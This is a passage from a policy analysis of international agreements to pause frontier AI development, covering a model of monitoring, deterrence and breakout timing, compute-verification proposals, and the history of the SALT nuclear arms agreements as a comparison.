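In the next table, from Gan's results, the follower is still six months behind but has more computing power and gets less help from copying. It starts at the same speed in every row except the last, where it starts faster because it has as much computing power as the leader. The first column shows the share of the leader's computing power that would be needed to produce the follower's own research.

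| Follower's computing power | Share of progress from copying | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| about 7% | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| about 18% | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 6.0 | never starts |
| 100% | 0% | 4.4 | never starts |

A follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with its own chips doesn't. Deterring a follower with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main scenario. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and even this agreement could start.

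When the two countries are also level in capability, either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. If merely being ahead were decisive, monitoring could not deter a breakout. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive, measured in months of progress at the speed possible when the pause begins. If the cheating country needs a lead of Δ months, a breakout that starts d months into the pause takes 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)) months. A 12-month lead takes 12 months to build if the breakout starts when the pause begins, and about 7 months if it starts a year later.

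| Lead needed to be decisive | Agreement between equals lasts until month |
|---|---|
| 6 months | never starts |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

The agreement between equals ends at month 12.4, compared with month 18.9 in the main scenario, but the two dates depend on different assumptions about a breakout by a country already at the frontier, so by themselves they don't show that parity makes an agreement harder to keep. In the main scenario, the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats, however late in the pause that happens. If the follower's response time shrinks as it does between equals, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the unequal pair's agreement also ends at month 12.4.

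Gan's formulas give full equals an agreement at least as long as the one between the main scenario's leader and follower, if both pairs are held to the same standard. Both agreements end on the same date unless the decisive lead is longer than about 15.5 months, in which case the one between equals lasts longer. How much time equals have therefore also depends on how much a lead is worth.

The hardest rival to deter is one with as much computing power as the leader but slightly less capable AI. This result assumes that the leader has lost once the rival catches up, which makes a rival six months behind harder to deter than one that is already level. The assumption makes sense only if the leader's security depends on staying ahead.

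### What each side expects from a race

So far, each country has expected half of the strategic control, both in a race and under an agreement. A leader would probably expect more. The next table changes the shares but keeps the catch-up times from the main scenario.

| Leader's share of control | Follower's share | Critical window (months) | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 5.4 | 25.7 |
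| 50% | 50% | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 45% | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 40% | 11.2 | 2.9 |

A follower is easier to hold to a deal when it has better prospects in a race. With a 50 percent chance of winning the race, it gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and a successful breakout would bring it another 0.7. At 40 percent, those gains are 1.38 and 1.06. A successful breakout wins full control whatever the starting position, so it is more tempting to a country that would get less without it.

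If two countries have equally long response windows and differ only in their expected shares, the critical window is shortest when the shares are equal. This favors Goldstein and Salib's view that close rivals have good reason to stop.

Better terms for the follower can have much the same effect as better prospects in a race. In the last row, the follower gets 40 percent under the agreement because it would get 40 percent in a race. If the agreement instead gives each country half, while the leader still expects 60 percent in a race, then by the same formulas it lasts until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. The leader gains less than before, but still enough to pay for the monitoring.

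### What the dates depend on

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the values placed on survival and control, and says that no evidence guides them. Gan also chose the monitoring cost and the chances of catastrophe. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and a country that responds in time always recovers its position.

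Deterrence is also a weaker standard than many governments would accept. The monitoring in the example is enough to deter a rational country from cheating, but a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent with a 12-month window would require each country to spend 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. A government that doubts its rival is rational, or suspects that the rival values victory more than the model assumes, may want that extra protection but find it too expensive.

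The threat to resume the race must also be believable. In the example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. But if racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulations, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join the race. Monitoring cannot deter a follower who knows this. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. Greater shared danger gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but it can also make them less willing to enforce it.

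### Leaving little to hide

The secret programs in these calculations can use all of a country's research computing power, which would be hard to do if inspectors were watching its data centers. Two detailed proposals would put nearly all AI chips under inspection, leaving a cheating country few chips for a secret program.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. A contributor to the scenario describes its verification terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

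1. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They locate existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centers. The project expects to find 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work.

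In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, explains that a developer audited once a month could misbehave as soon as the auditors left. Under Plan A, the research sites would publish live logs of their work, so rival companies and foreign governments could spot a dangerous experiment almost at once.

The project also planned for cheating with the remaining 1.5 percent. In one version of the scenario, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Under Gan's assumptions, a secret program that had 1.5 percent of a country's chips and used them all for research would run at roughly 17 percent of the speed of an open program that used half of the country's chips for research. If it couldn't get more chips, it would need about eight years to build a lead that equals could build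 in 12 months at the start of a pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

This gives inspectors much more time, and the time doesn't shrink as the licensed data centers grow. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden program could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centers to get there in months. On that view, hidden programs are not a reason to prefer the current race, but they would still be a problem for the agreement because they would continue while the open projects paused.

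A commenter speaking for the project in a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* estimated about a 10 percent chance that a covert program would match top human experts in every field before 2040 without being detected, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker by then. By these estimates, undetected cheating is a smaller threat than the parties losing interest, quarreling or leaving openly.

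### Limits on training and research

The other proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would restrict training based on the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | no approval needed |
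| 10²² to 10²⁴ | approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | prohibited |

The treaty would set a low limit on the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to search for hidden chips.

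Counting chips and operations is not enough if developers learn to train models more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, training a model like R1 would take about 5 × 10²² operations after four years, and the treaty's prohibition would no longer cover it. Eventually people could train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, which inspectors couldn't realistically monitor.

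The draft would therefore ban research that makes general AI systems more capable. This ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because researchers can work on an idea without a data center. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

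Plan A would do almost the opposite and publish discoveries. Publication prevents one country from gaining a lead through a secret idea, but a country that later leaves the agreement would know which prohibited methods to use. Between equals, that risk matters less than the draft's main weakness, which is that a ban could leave one side with a discovery the other doesn't know about.

### Breaking out in the open

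A country doesn't have to hide a breakout if it can win before anyone stops it. It could expel the inspectors and use every chip on its territory. Verification would reveal this immediately, but other countries might have very little time to respond.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how short the time to catch cheating could become. Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, a burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

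Plan A proposes making new data centers easy for the rival to destroy. The United States might build its data centers in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, because attacks there would be less likely to start a wider war. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received codes from the rival country. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy its rival's data centers if it expected to lose its own in return. The attacker would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could replace the data centers, and by then those factories and robots could make up most of the economy.

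Enforcing an agreement can also hurt one country much more than the other, even if they are close to parity while it holds. Forethought notes that the United States would have about twice China's computing power in the 2040 scenario, but about ten times as much if both lost their new data centers and fell back on older chips in storage. China would therefore have to accept a much worse position to punish an American breakout.

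An agreement could avoid much of this by limiting the growth of computing power. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so holding it constant would keep the follower's catch-up time at 12 months. Forethought leans toward starting with such a limit and letting software improve slowly, but acknowledges that better software would leak to secret programs more easily than better hardware. Scher and colleagues considered having governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them, in which case a cheating country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this stricter option because they wanted people to keep using existing AI systems.

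### What inspectors can check today

To verify an agreement, inspectors must check what happens inside declared data centers and establish that no important ones remain undeclared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the difficulty of proving such a negative among the main challenges, though it judges that AI verification may be workable.

Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), because developers need it to build the most capable systems. Governments can control where chips go or change their design to help with monitoring. Counting chips requires no new technology, and according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers to count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed.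 But inspectors would need the owner's permission to enter, and a camera cannot show whether a chip is serving customers or training a new model.

To check what a group of chips is being used for, inspectors could record the data entering and leaving it and repeat a random sample of the calculations on another computer. If the results differ, the chips may have been doing something else. A small sample can be enough because training a model takes a huge number of calculations. If inspectors repeat one in 1,000, a developer that slips in 1,000 forbidden calculations has a 63 percent chance of getting caught, and one that slips in 5,000 has a 99 percent chance.

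This method is at the pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is testing a version on one rack of Nvidia chips. Astral Codex Ten expects the tools for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is more skeptical, pointing out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't yet exist.

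If the tools work, they may be cheap. According to 80,000 Hours, the project estimates that they would cost less than $10 billion for the initial equipment, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. Cheap monitoring would help equally matched countries most. If a six-month lead is decisive, two such countries can never start an agreement at Gan's original price. Under the formulas, they could keep one until about month 11 at half that price, and for the whole three-year pause at a tenth of it. These costs include only money and labor.

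### When inspection exposes secrets

Gan leaves out another drawback of inspection. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the transparency needed to show compliance can itself threaten a country's security. The SALT agreements could rely on satellites to count missile launchers without sending inspectors into the other side's bases. Satellites can show a data center but not what its chips are calculating, so inspectors checking an AI agreement need to get much closer.

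In an agreement between a leader and a follower, revealing secrets through inspections mainly hurts the leader. The follower's inspectors may learn methods that would otherwise have taken them months to discover, while the leader learns less in return. Copying those methods also helps the follower catch up sooner, so inspections meant to protect the time available to respond to cheating could instead shorten it.

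Equals have less to fear from inspections if each learns about as much as it reveals, because neither gains a lead. But two countries can be level overall while each knows something important that the other doesn't, and one leaked method could then give a rival the small advantage that both fear. Inspectors may also learn how to sabotage a data center, which is dangerous however close the rivals are.

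Even a modest loss of security could prevent an agreement. Suppose the countries are level and a 12-month lead is decisive. When the pause begins, each is 0.64 better off than in a race, after paying for monitoring at Gan's original price. A year later, each is only 0.03 better off. If either country thinks inspection exposes secrets worth more than that, it will prefer to race. Cheaper monitoring would let the countries accept a larger loss of security, provided it didn't expose more secrets.

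Engineers are trying to design inspections that reveal less. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a "Glass Perimeter". A device would split the signal on the fiber-optic cable entering a data center so that the operator and the inspector could process the same data on separate computers. A second splitter would let both see what leaves the building. The design is at an early stage but mostly combines existing technologies. Friedman objects that countries would still have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

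Plan A largely avoids the problem of leaks by making research public, though customers' conversations with AI systems would stay private. Equals could accept this more easily than a leader could, because neither would give up an overall advantage. The United States would give up much of its lead. Forethought expects that under Plan A, China would catch up in algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power. China would then be much better placed to win if the deal collapsed and the race resumed.

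## What Soviet nuclear parity did for the SALT agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons at about the time the Soviet Union reached rough parity. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and led to two agreements, which the countries' leaders signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted missile defenses, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. In 1967, when the United States was far ahead, Moscow had not answered an American invitation to start talks. The timing suggests that parity made an agreement possible, but other obstacles also disappeared in the same few years.

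### From superiority to parity

NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists 7,211 American strategic warheads for 1962, nearly all for bombers. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that year. After backing down in the Cuban missile crisis that October, it began building many more. An American intelligence estimate published by the State Department's Office of the Historian put Soviet ICBM launchers at 205 to 235 in mid-1964. NRDC lists 952 American ICBM warheads for that year, when each missile carried one.

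In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of American and Soviet strategic weapons, including defenses. Soviet diplomats objected that a freeze would require too much inspection and would leave room for a planned NATO nuclear fleet, according to a declassified history of the Johnson years by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025). The agency also concluded that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American superiority. The Soviet Union wanted each side to keep only a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles, perhaps fewer than 100, until disarmament was complete. The United States refused, partly because this would have ended its superiority.

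By late 1966 the Soviet Union was starting to deploy ABMs, and Johnson tried again. He wrote to Premier Alexei Kosygin in January 1967 that Soviet defenses would push the United States to build its own and add offensive missiles, and that the Soviet Union would then probably build more too. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko accused Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing situation. He had a point, because the deputy director of the arms control agency was telling colleagues that a freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs, and General Wheeler, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to maintain overall superiority.

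In March the United States said it did not want to freeze an advantage for either side and offered to begin talks on April 12, but Moscow ignored the invitation. When Johnson met Kosygin in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, Kosygin saw no chance of disarmament while the conflicts in Vietnam and the Middle East continued.

In July 1968 Johnson announced that the two governments had agreed to talks, and Moscow proposed starting them on September 30. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia on August 20. Some American officials still wanted to go ahead, but the talks did not open until November 17, 1969, under President Richard Nixon.

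By the summer of 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in ICBMs, with about 1,000 to the United States' 1,054, according to Time's *SALT*. The United States was still far ahead in missile submarines, by 41 to 9, and in long-range bombers, by 590 to 150. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* reported that by October 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers. The United States had stayed at 1,054 ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers since 1967, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

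The 1972 agreements set these limits:

| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if neither side retires older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if each retires as many older ones as allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| ABM interceptors | 200 | 200 |

The agreement's protocol, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), set the submarine limits. The agreement gave no number for ICBMs. It barred each side from starting construction of new ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, which limited each to those it had already built or begun. Four days before the signing, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) counted 1,527 finished Soviet launchers and 91 under construction, for a total of 1,618. NATO (1973) used the same total.

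### The case that parity opened the way

*SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's official history, attributes Nixon's decision to enter the talks to the arrival of strategic parity, which it defines as each side's ability to absorb a devastating first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Time's *Arms Control* reports that just before the talks began, Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, believed that no significant strategic gap remained and that this would make it easier for the two countries to limit the arms race.

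The Soviet record supports Arbatov. Moscow rejected a freeze when the United States had more than four times as many ICBMs, which would have locked the Soviet Union into second place. It accepted one after overtaking the United States in ICBMs, when a freeze would confirm its new status.

The same concern affected the wording of a statement of principles that the two governments discussed in late 1968. Soviet officials wanted it to promise "equal security" for both sides. The Pentagon wanted to remove "equal", fearing it implied equal numbers of some weapons. American officials settled on a version in which "security should be assured equally for both sides".

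Parity changed the American position too. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs would accept a limit only if it kept the United States ahead in overall numbers. That was no longer realistic when Nixon took office. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) quotes a note in which Nixon told his adviser Henry Kissinger that the Soviets had "closed the gap", and that "we must see that the gap is not widened on the other side."

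Nixon's note suggests that he cared less about parity than about falling behind. The Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year and the United States none. A country that expects its rival to overtake it has good reason to want a freeze. The rising country normally doesn't, which is why large shifts in power can wreck a bargain, as Powell found. But the Soviet Union expected to fall behind in other areas, because the United States had better missile defenses and was about to put several warheads on each missile. So each side could hope to stop the competition it was losing. Overall parity might be neither necessary nor sufficient for rivals to have this reason to bargain.

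The dates also don't fully fit the official explanation. By the Pentagon's definition, strategic parity arrived well before 1969. Cameron writes that by 1963 President Kennedy understood that an American first strike could not meaningfully limit the damage from Soviet retaliation. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said publicly in September 1967 that the United States had no first-strike capability and that the Soviet Union could inflict unacceptable damage on it. Yet the Soviet Union kept building weapons and showed little interest in talks until 1968.

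If parity instead means equal numbers, it came too late to explain the Soviet decision to talk. The Pentagon estimated that in September 1968 the United States had about 4,200 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,100. The explanation that best fits the dates is that the Soviet Union had almost caught up in ICBMs, the most visible measure, and could expect to pass the United States during the talks.

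### Satellites, missile defense and Vietnam

The freeze Johnson proposed in 1964 would have required inspectors on Soviet territory. A Soviet ambassador hinted privately that something might be possible if Washington dropped that demand. By 1967 the United States was willing to rely on satellites and other intelligence, although the Joint Chiefs and the CIA doubted these would be enough. Both 1972 agreements relied on such "national technical means" and forbade each side to interfere with the other's or hide weapons from them.

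Satellites made the SALT agreements much easier to accept, but they weren't enough to produce them. The American offer of March 1967 already relied on intelligence gathering instead of inspectors to verify compliance, and the Soviet government still didn't reply.

Soviet thinking about missile defense also changed. In February 1967 Kosygin told reporters in London that a defensive system was not a cause of the arms race. At Glassboro, McNamara explained to him that offensive missiles could overwhelm defenses at lower cost, and Kosygin was shocked. By 1970 Soviet negotiators were pressing for a treaty on anti-ballistic missiles. According to Cameron, this was the area where they feared American technology most. The change owed more to the state of missile defense than to the balance in offensive missiles.

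American leaders had their own reasons to limit missile defenses. Johnson had told Kosygin that he was under pressure to spend $40 billion on them. Nixon wanted an ABM system partly as a bargaining chip, but the Senate approved the money by only one vote in August 1969. The system still gave him leverage, because Soviet leaders wanted to limit ABMs enough to accept a freeze on offensive launchers in return. This is some evidence that a lead helps a country bargain, though the lead was in one technology and the two countries were roughly level overall.

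In 1967 the Vietnam War gave Moscow a reason to put off arms control. Nixon and Kissinger at first hoped to use the prospect of talks to get Soviet help in ending the war. Cameron argues that by late 1970, with no progress on the war or on relations with China, Nixon needed a success and sped up the negotiations. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would combine an ABM treaty with limits on offensive weapons.

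The war had also turned much of Congress against new weapons. Cameron concludes that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the 1972 terms but could not get much better ones while Congress opposed new programs and the Soviet Union was still building. If Congress had been willing to pay for several hundred more missiles, the United States could have tried to restore its superiority instead.

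Parity is therefore hard to separate from the other causes. The Soviet build-up put pressure on Nixon because he couldn't easily answer it, and satellites made a freeze acceptable to Moscow only once its terms were acceptable. Parity was probably a condition for a freeze on offensive missiles. It was less clearly a condition for the ABM Treaty, since each side had reasons to limit defenses that did not depend on equal numbers of offensive missiles.

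### Limits as a way to compete

Some historians doubt that the two countries were trying to end the arms race. John Maurer, whose work Cameron summarizes, argues that the Nixon administration used SALT to cap Soviet missiles while moving the competition into technology, where the United States was traditionally strong. After signing, the administration went ahead with a new ICBM, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird made such improvements a condition of his support.

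Cameron sees the agreements as part of a wider effort to prevent war and preserve the two superpowers' dominance. Washington also had to reassure its allies, because its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons became less believable when the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in return. Nixon thought an American technological edge would help, and told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". Parity thus gave the United States reason to seek a new advantage as well as to limit weapons.

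The competitive reading explains why the limits covered launchers, where the Soviet Union was gaining, but not missile quality. It fits the ABM Treaty less well, since the treaty restrained a technology in which the United States was ahead. Supporters of this reading can answer that Congress might never have funded a full ABM system, so Nixon gave up something he was unlikely to get.

American officials also disagreed. *Negotiating Primacy*, an article on the later Strategic Arms Reduction Talks, uses Maurer's distinction between cooperative and competitive arms controllers. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, and Secretary of State William Rogers wanted to limit any weapon that might let one side escape retaliation. Laird wanted to keep American technological leads. Officials could support the same agreement for opposite reasons, so the American signature is weak evidence that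 the government had decided to stop racing.

If the competitive reading is right, parity made it easier to agree on limits that shifted the arms race to areas they didn't cover. That gives us much less evidence about whether rivals at parity would accept a pause that stopped the race altogether.

### Equal in which weapons?

The two arsenals were only roughly equal, and the negotiators had no single measure of strength that both sides accepted. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,358 missile launchers before any replacements and the United States 1,710. But the United States had more than twice as many warheads, more bombers and more accurate missiles, none of which the agreement limited. The United States also had bombers and missiles based near the Soviet Union, and Moscow agreed to leave these out of the agreement for the time being.

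Each government thought the other had the better deal. The Soviet delegation said its higher limit on submarines only partly made up for American submarine bases abroad and the submarines of America's NATO allies. It claimed the right to build more submarines if those allies did. The American delegation rejected the whole argument. In Washington, the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) warned officials that critics would complain the agreement "ratifies not parity but Soviet superiority". Critics would say that the Soviet Union could catch up in multiple warheads but the United States could not catch up in launchers.

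Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who favored strong defenses, got Congress to act on that complaint. When Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972, it adopted the Jackson amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Because a treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, Nixon also took the unusual step of letting Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative in the talks.

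Under the amendment, negotiators could no longer offer more launchers to one side and more warheads to the other if the totals looked unequal. That kind of exchange had made the 1972 agreement possible. In August 1974 Kissinger suggested letting the Soviet Union have more launchers in return for an American advantage in missiles with multiple warheads. James Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, dismissed the idea.

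Schlesinger called for "essential equivalence", which included roughly equal throw weight, the payload a missile can carry. Soviet missiles were much larger, so each could eventually carry more or bigger warheads. Officials worried that a few hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. Schlesinger argued that equal numbers of launchers or warheads would not prevent this.

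His critics had strong arguments. Most American missiles at sea would have survived such an attack, so the United States could still have retaliated, as the Pentagon's own definition of strategic parity required. The Joint Chiefs thought in 1972 that a successful strike with existing Soviet missiles would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The Air Force, which operated the ICBMs, thought the danger was greatly exaggerated. Schlesinger replied in effect that being able to retaliate was not enough, because a president who had lost the ICBMs could respond only by attacking Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones.

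American officials preparing for SALT II, the second round of talks, considered three possible ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, each the same for both sides.

| Equal ceiling | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| 2,500, the Soviet level | Congress might not pay for an American build-up |
| 2,200, the American level | the Soviet Union would have to make cuts alone |
| about 1,500 | both would have to make large cuts, and officials had not worked out the details |

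At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The totals were equal, as Jackson had demanded, but by the figures in the table the Soviet Union had to give up only about 100, and the United States could add about 200. The deal left out the American forces based near the Soviet Union and did not equalize throw weight. Equal limits were easiest to agree on near the larger side's existing total, where they restrained neither side very much.

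Parity does not always make it easier to agree on equal limits, because rivals can be level overall while each is ahead in something different. Identical limits on one weapon may then hurt one of them more, while unequal limits look unfair to its legislature.

### The weapon left unlimited

A multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, or **MIRV**, lets one missile deliver several warheads to separate targets. The United States put MIRVs on its ICBMs in 1970 and on its submarine missiles in 1971. Neither of the 1972 SALT agreements limited MIRVs.

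Officials had foreseen the problem. In August 1968, the American committee preparing for the talks decided that MIRV flight tests should continue on schedule, and it proposed limits that did not cover MIRVs. In October, the deputy director of the arms control agency urged Secretary of State Dean Rusk to press for immediate talks, because further tests might prevent them from succeeding. Rusk declined to pass the advice to Johnson. A year later, Smith wanted a ban on MIRV tests to be the first subject of negotiation, but the Pentagon wanted to continue testing.

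By then a ban was harder to arrange. Time magazine expected the Soviet Union to put off serious bargaining until it had caught up, and satellites could be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile. The delay after Czechoslovakia may therefore have reduced the chance of a ban, although nobody knows whether an earlier start would have produced one. The case is consistent with Koubi's claim that states can restrict a weapon only before the breakthrough that makes it work.

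An example shows why multiple warheads mattered so much. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries a single warhead, a country that fires all of its missiles destroys 800 silos on average. It then has no missiles left, while its rival has 200.

If every missile has three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys 960 silos on average and keeps 333 missiles, while its rival has 40 left. Both cases start with the same number of launchers, but the second gives each side a reason to strike first.

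A freeze on launchers increases the danger of a first strike on missile silos, because neither side can protect itself by building more silos that the other would have to hit. *Negotiating Primacy* notes that Thomas Schelling, an economist whose ideas had shaped American arms control, recognized this flaw in the Interim Agreement. Submarines reduced the danger because an attacker could not easily find them.

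The Pentagon's public estimates of strategic warheads show how far the race continued.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 1967 | 4,500 | 1,000 |
| September 1969 | 4,200 | 1,350 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 |
| September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| January 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

Each side added about 3,500 warheads between mid-1972 and January 1980. The United States added most of its warheads in the first few years, and the Soviet Union added most of its in the last few, after deploying its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974. Both countries were already developing MIRVs, so the agreement did not cause this increase, but it left them free to concentrate on MIRVs. The official history concludes that SALT's failure to limit MIRVs and modernization made the arms race worse.

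The new warheads also increased the danger of a first strike. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that this favored the United States, because more of the Soviet arsenal was in fixed silos. By 1980, American estimates put 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads on ICBMs, mostly in such silos, compared with 24 percent of American warheads on ICBMs. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union had the advantage. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and the growth of its ICBM force increasingly looked like a threat to the strategic balance.

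The United States and the Soviet Union seemed equal in nuclear strength in 1972, but the SALT limits did not settle who was ahead, and the two countries argued about it for the rest of the decade.

### Wanting, settling and keeping SALT

Parity's main effect was to make both countries want a limit on offensive missiles. A limit would no longer lock the Soviet Union into second place, and the United States no longer had a large lead to protect. But neither wanted to limit every weapon. The National Security Archive (2021), which publishes declassified documents, finds that both superpowers sought an advantage and neither wanted an inferior position. They shared an interest in limiting the weapons in which each feared falling behind or wasting money.

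The two sides reached agreement by postponing what they could not settle. The Interim Agreement barred them from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the delegations never agreed on what counted as heavy. The United States withdrew its proposal to ban mobile ICBM launchers, then announced that it would regard deploying them as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls the agreement "essentially a holding action" to give negotiators more time. The postponed questions were among the hardest, and the negotiators took until June 1979 to finish SALT II, which the Senate never approved.

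Keeping the 1972 limits was easier. Silos take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph the work. In 1968 Rusk and the head of the arms control agency told Johnson that American intelligence would detect serious violations in time to respond. The Pentagon judged that the United States could still destroy the Soviet Union after a Soviet first strike, even if Moscow abandoned the proposed agreement. A few dozen secret launchers would have brought little advantage, so each side had plenty of time to respond and little reason to cheat. Parity had this effect only because both arsenals were so large.

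The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. By the time it was signed, the United States had warned that it might withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They missed that deadline, but according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the United States did not leave until June 2002.

An AI agreement that limited only the number of large data centers would leave the same kind of gap as a launcher limit that ignored MIRVs.

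## Arms agreements made without parity, and parity without agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT agreements as their arsenals approached parity, but this one case cannot show that parity mattered. The timing may have been a coincidence if rivals agree just as often when one is far ahead, and parity is not enough by itself if evenly matched rivals often fail to agree.

### Unequal rivals who negotiated

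In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships and battlecruisers by fixed ratios. The United States and Britain could keep 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, notes that Britain gave up naval superiority for parity with the United States. Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but settled for 60, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. The three largest navies scrapped dozens of ships. The limits held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Japan later demanded equality, and in December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936.

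In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. Its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control every mine and plant that could supply bomb material, inspect all countries, and punish violators, with no state able to veto the penalty. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect. Under the Baruch Plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop their bomb work while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to build more. Soviet diplomats wanted to ban and destroy existing bombs first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

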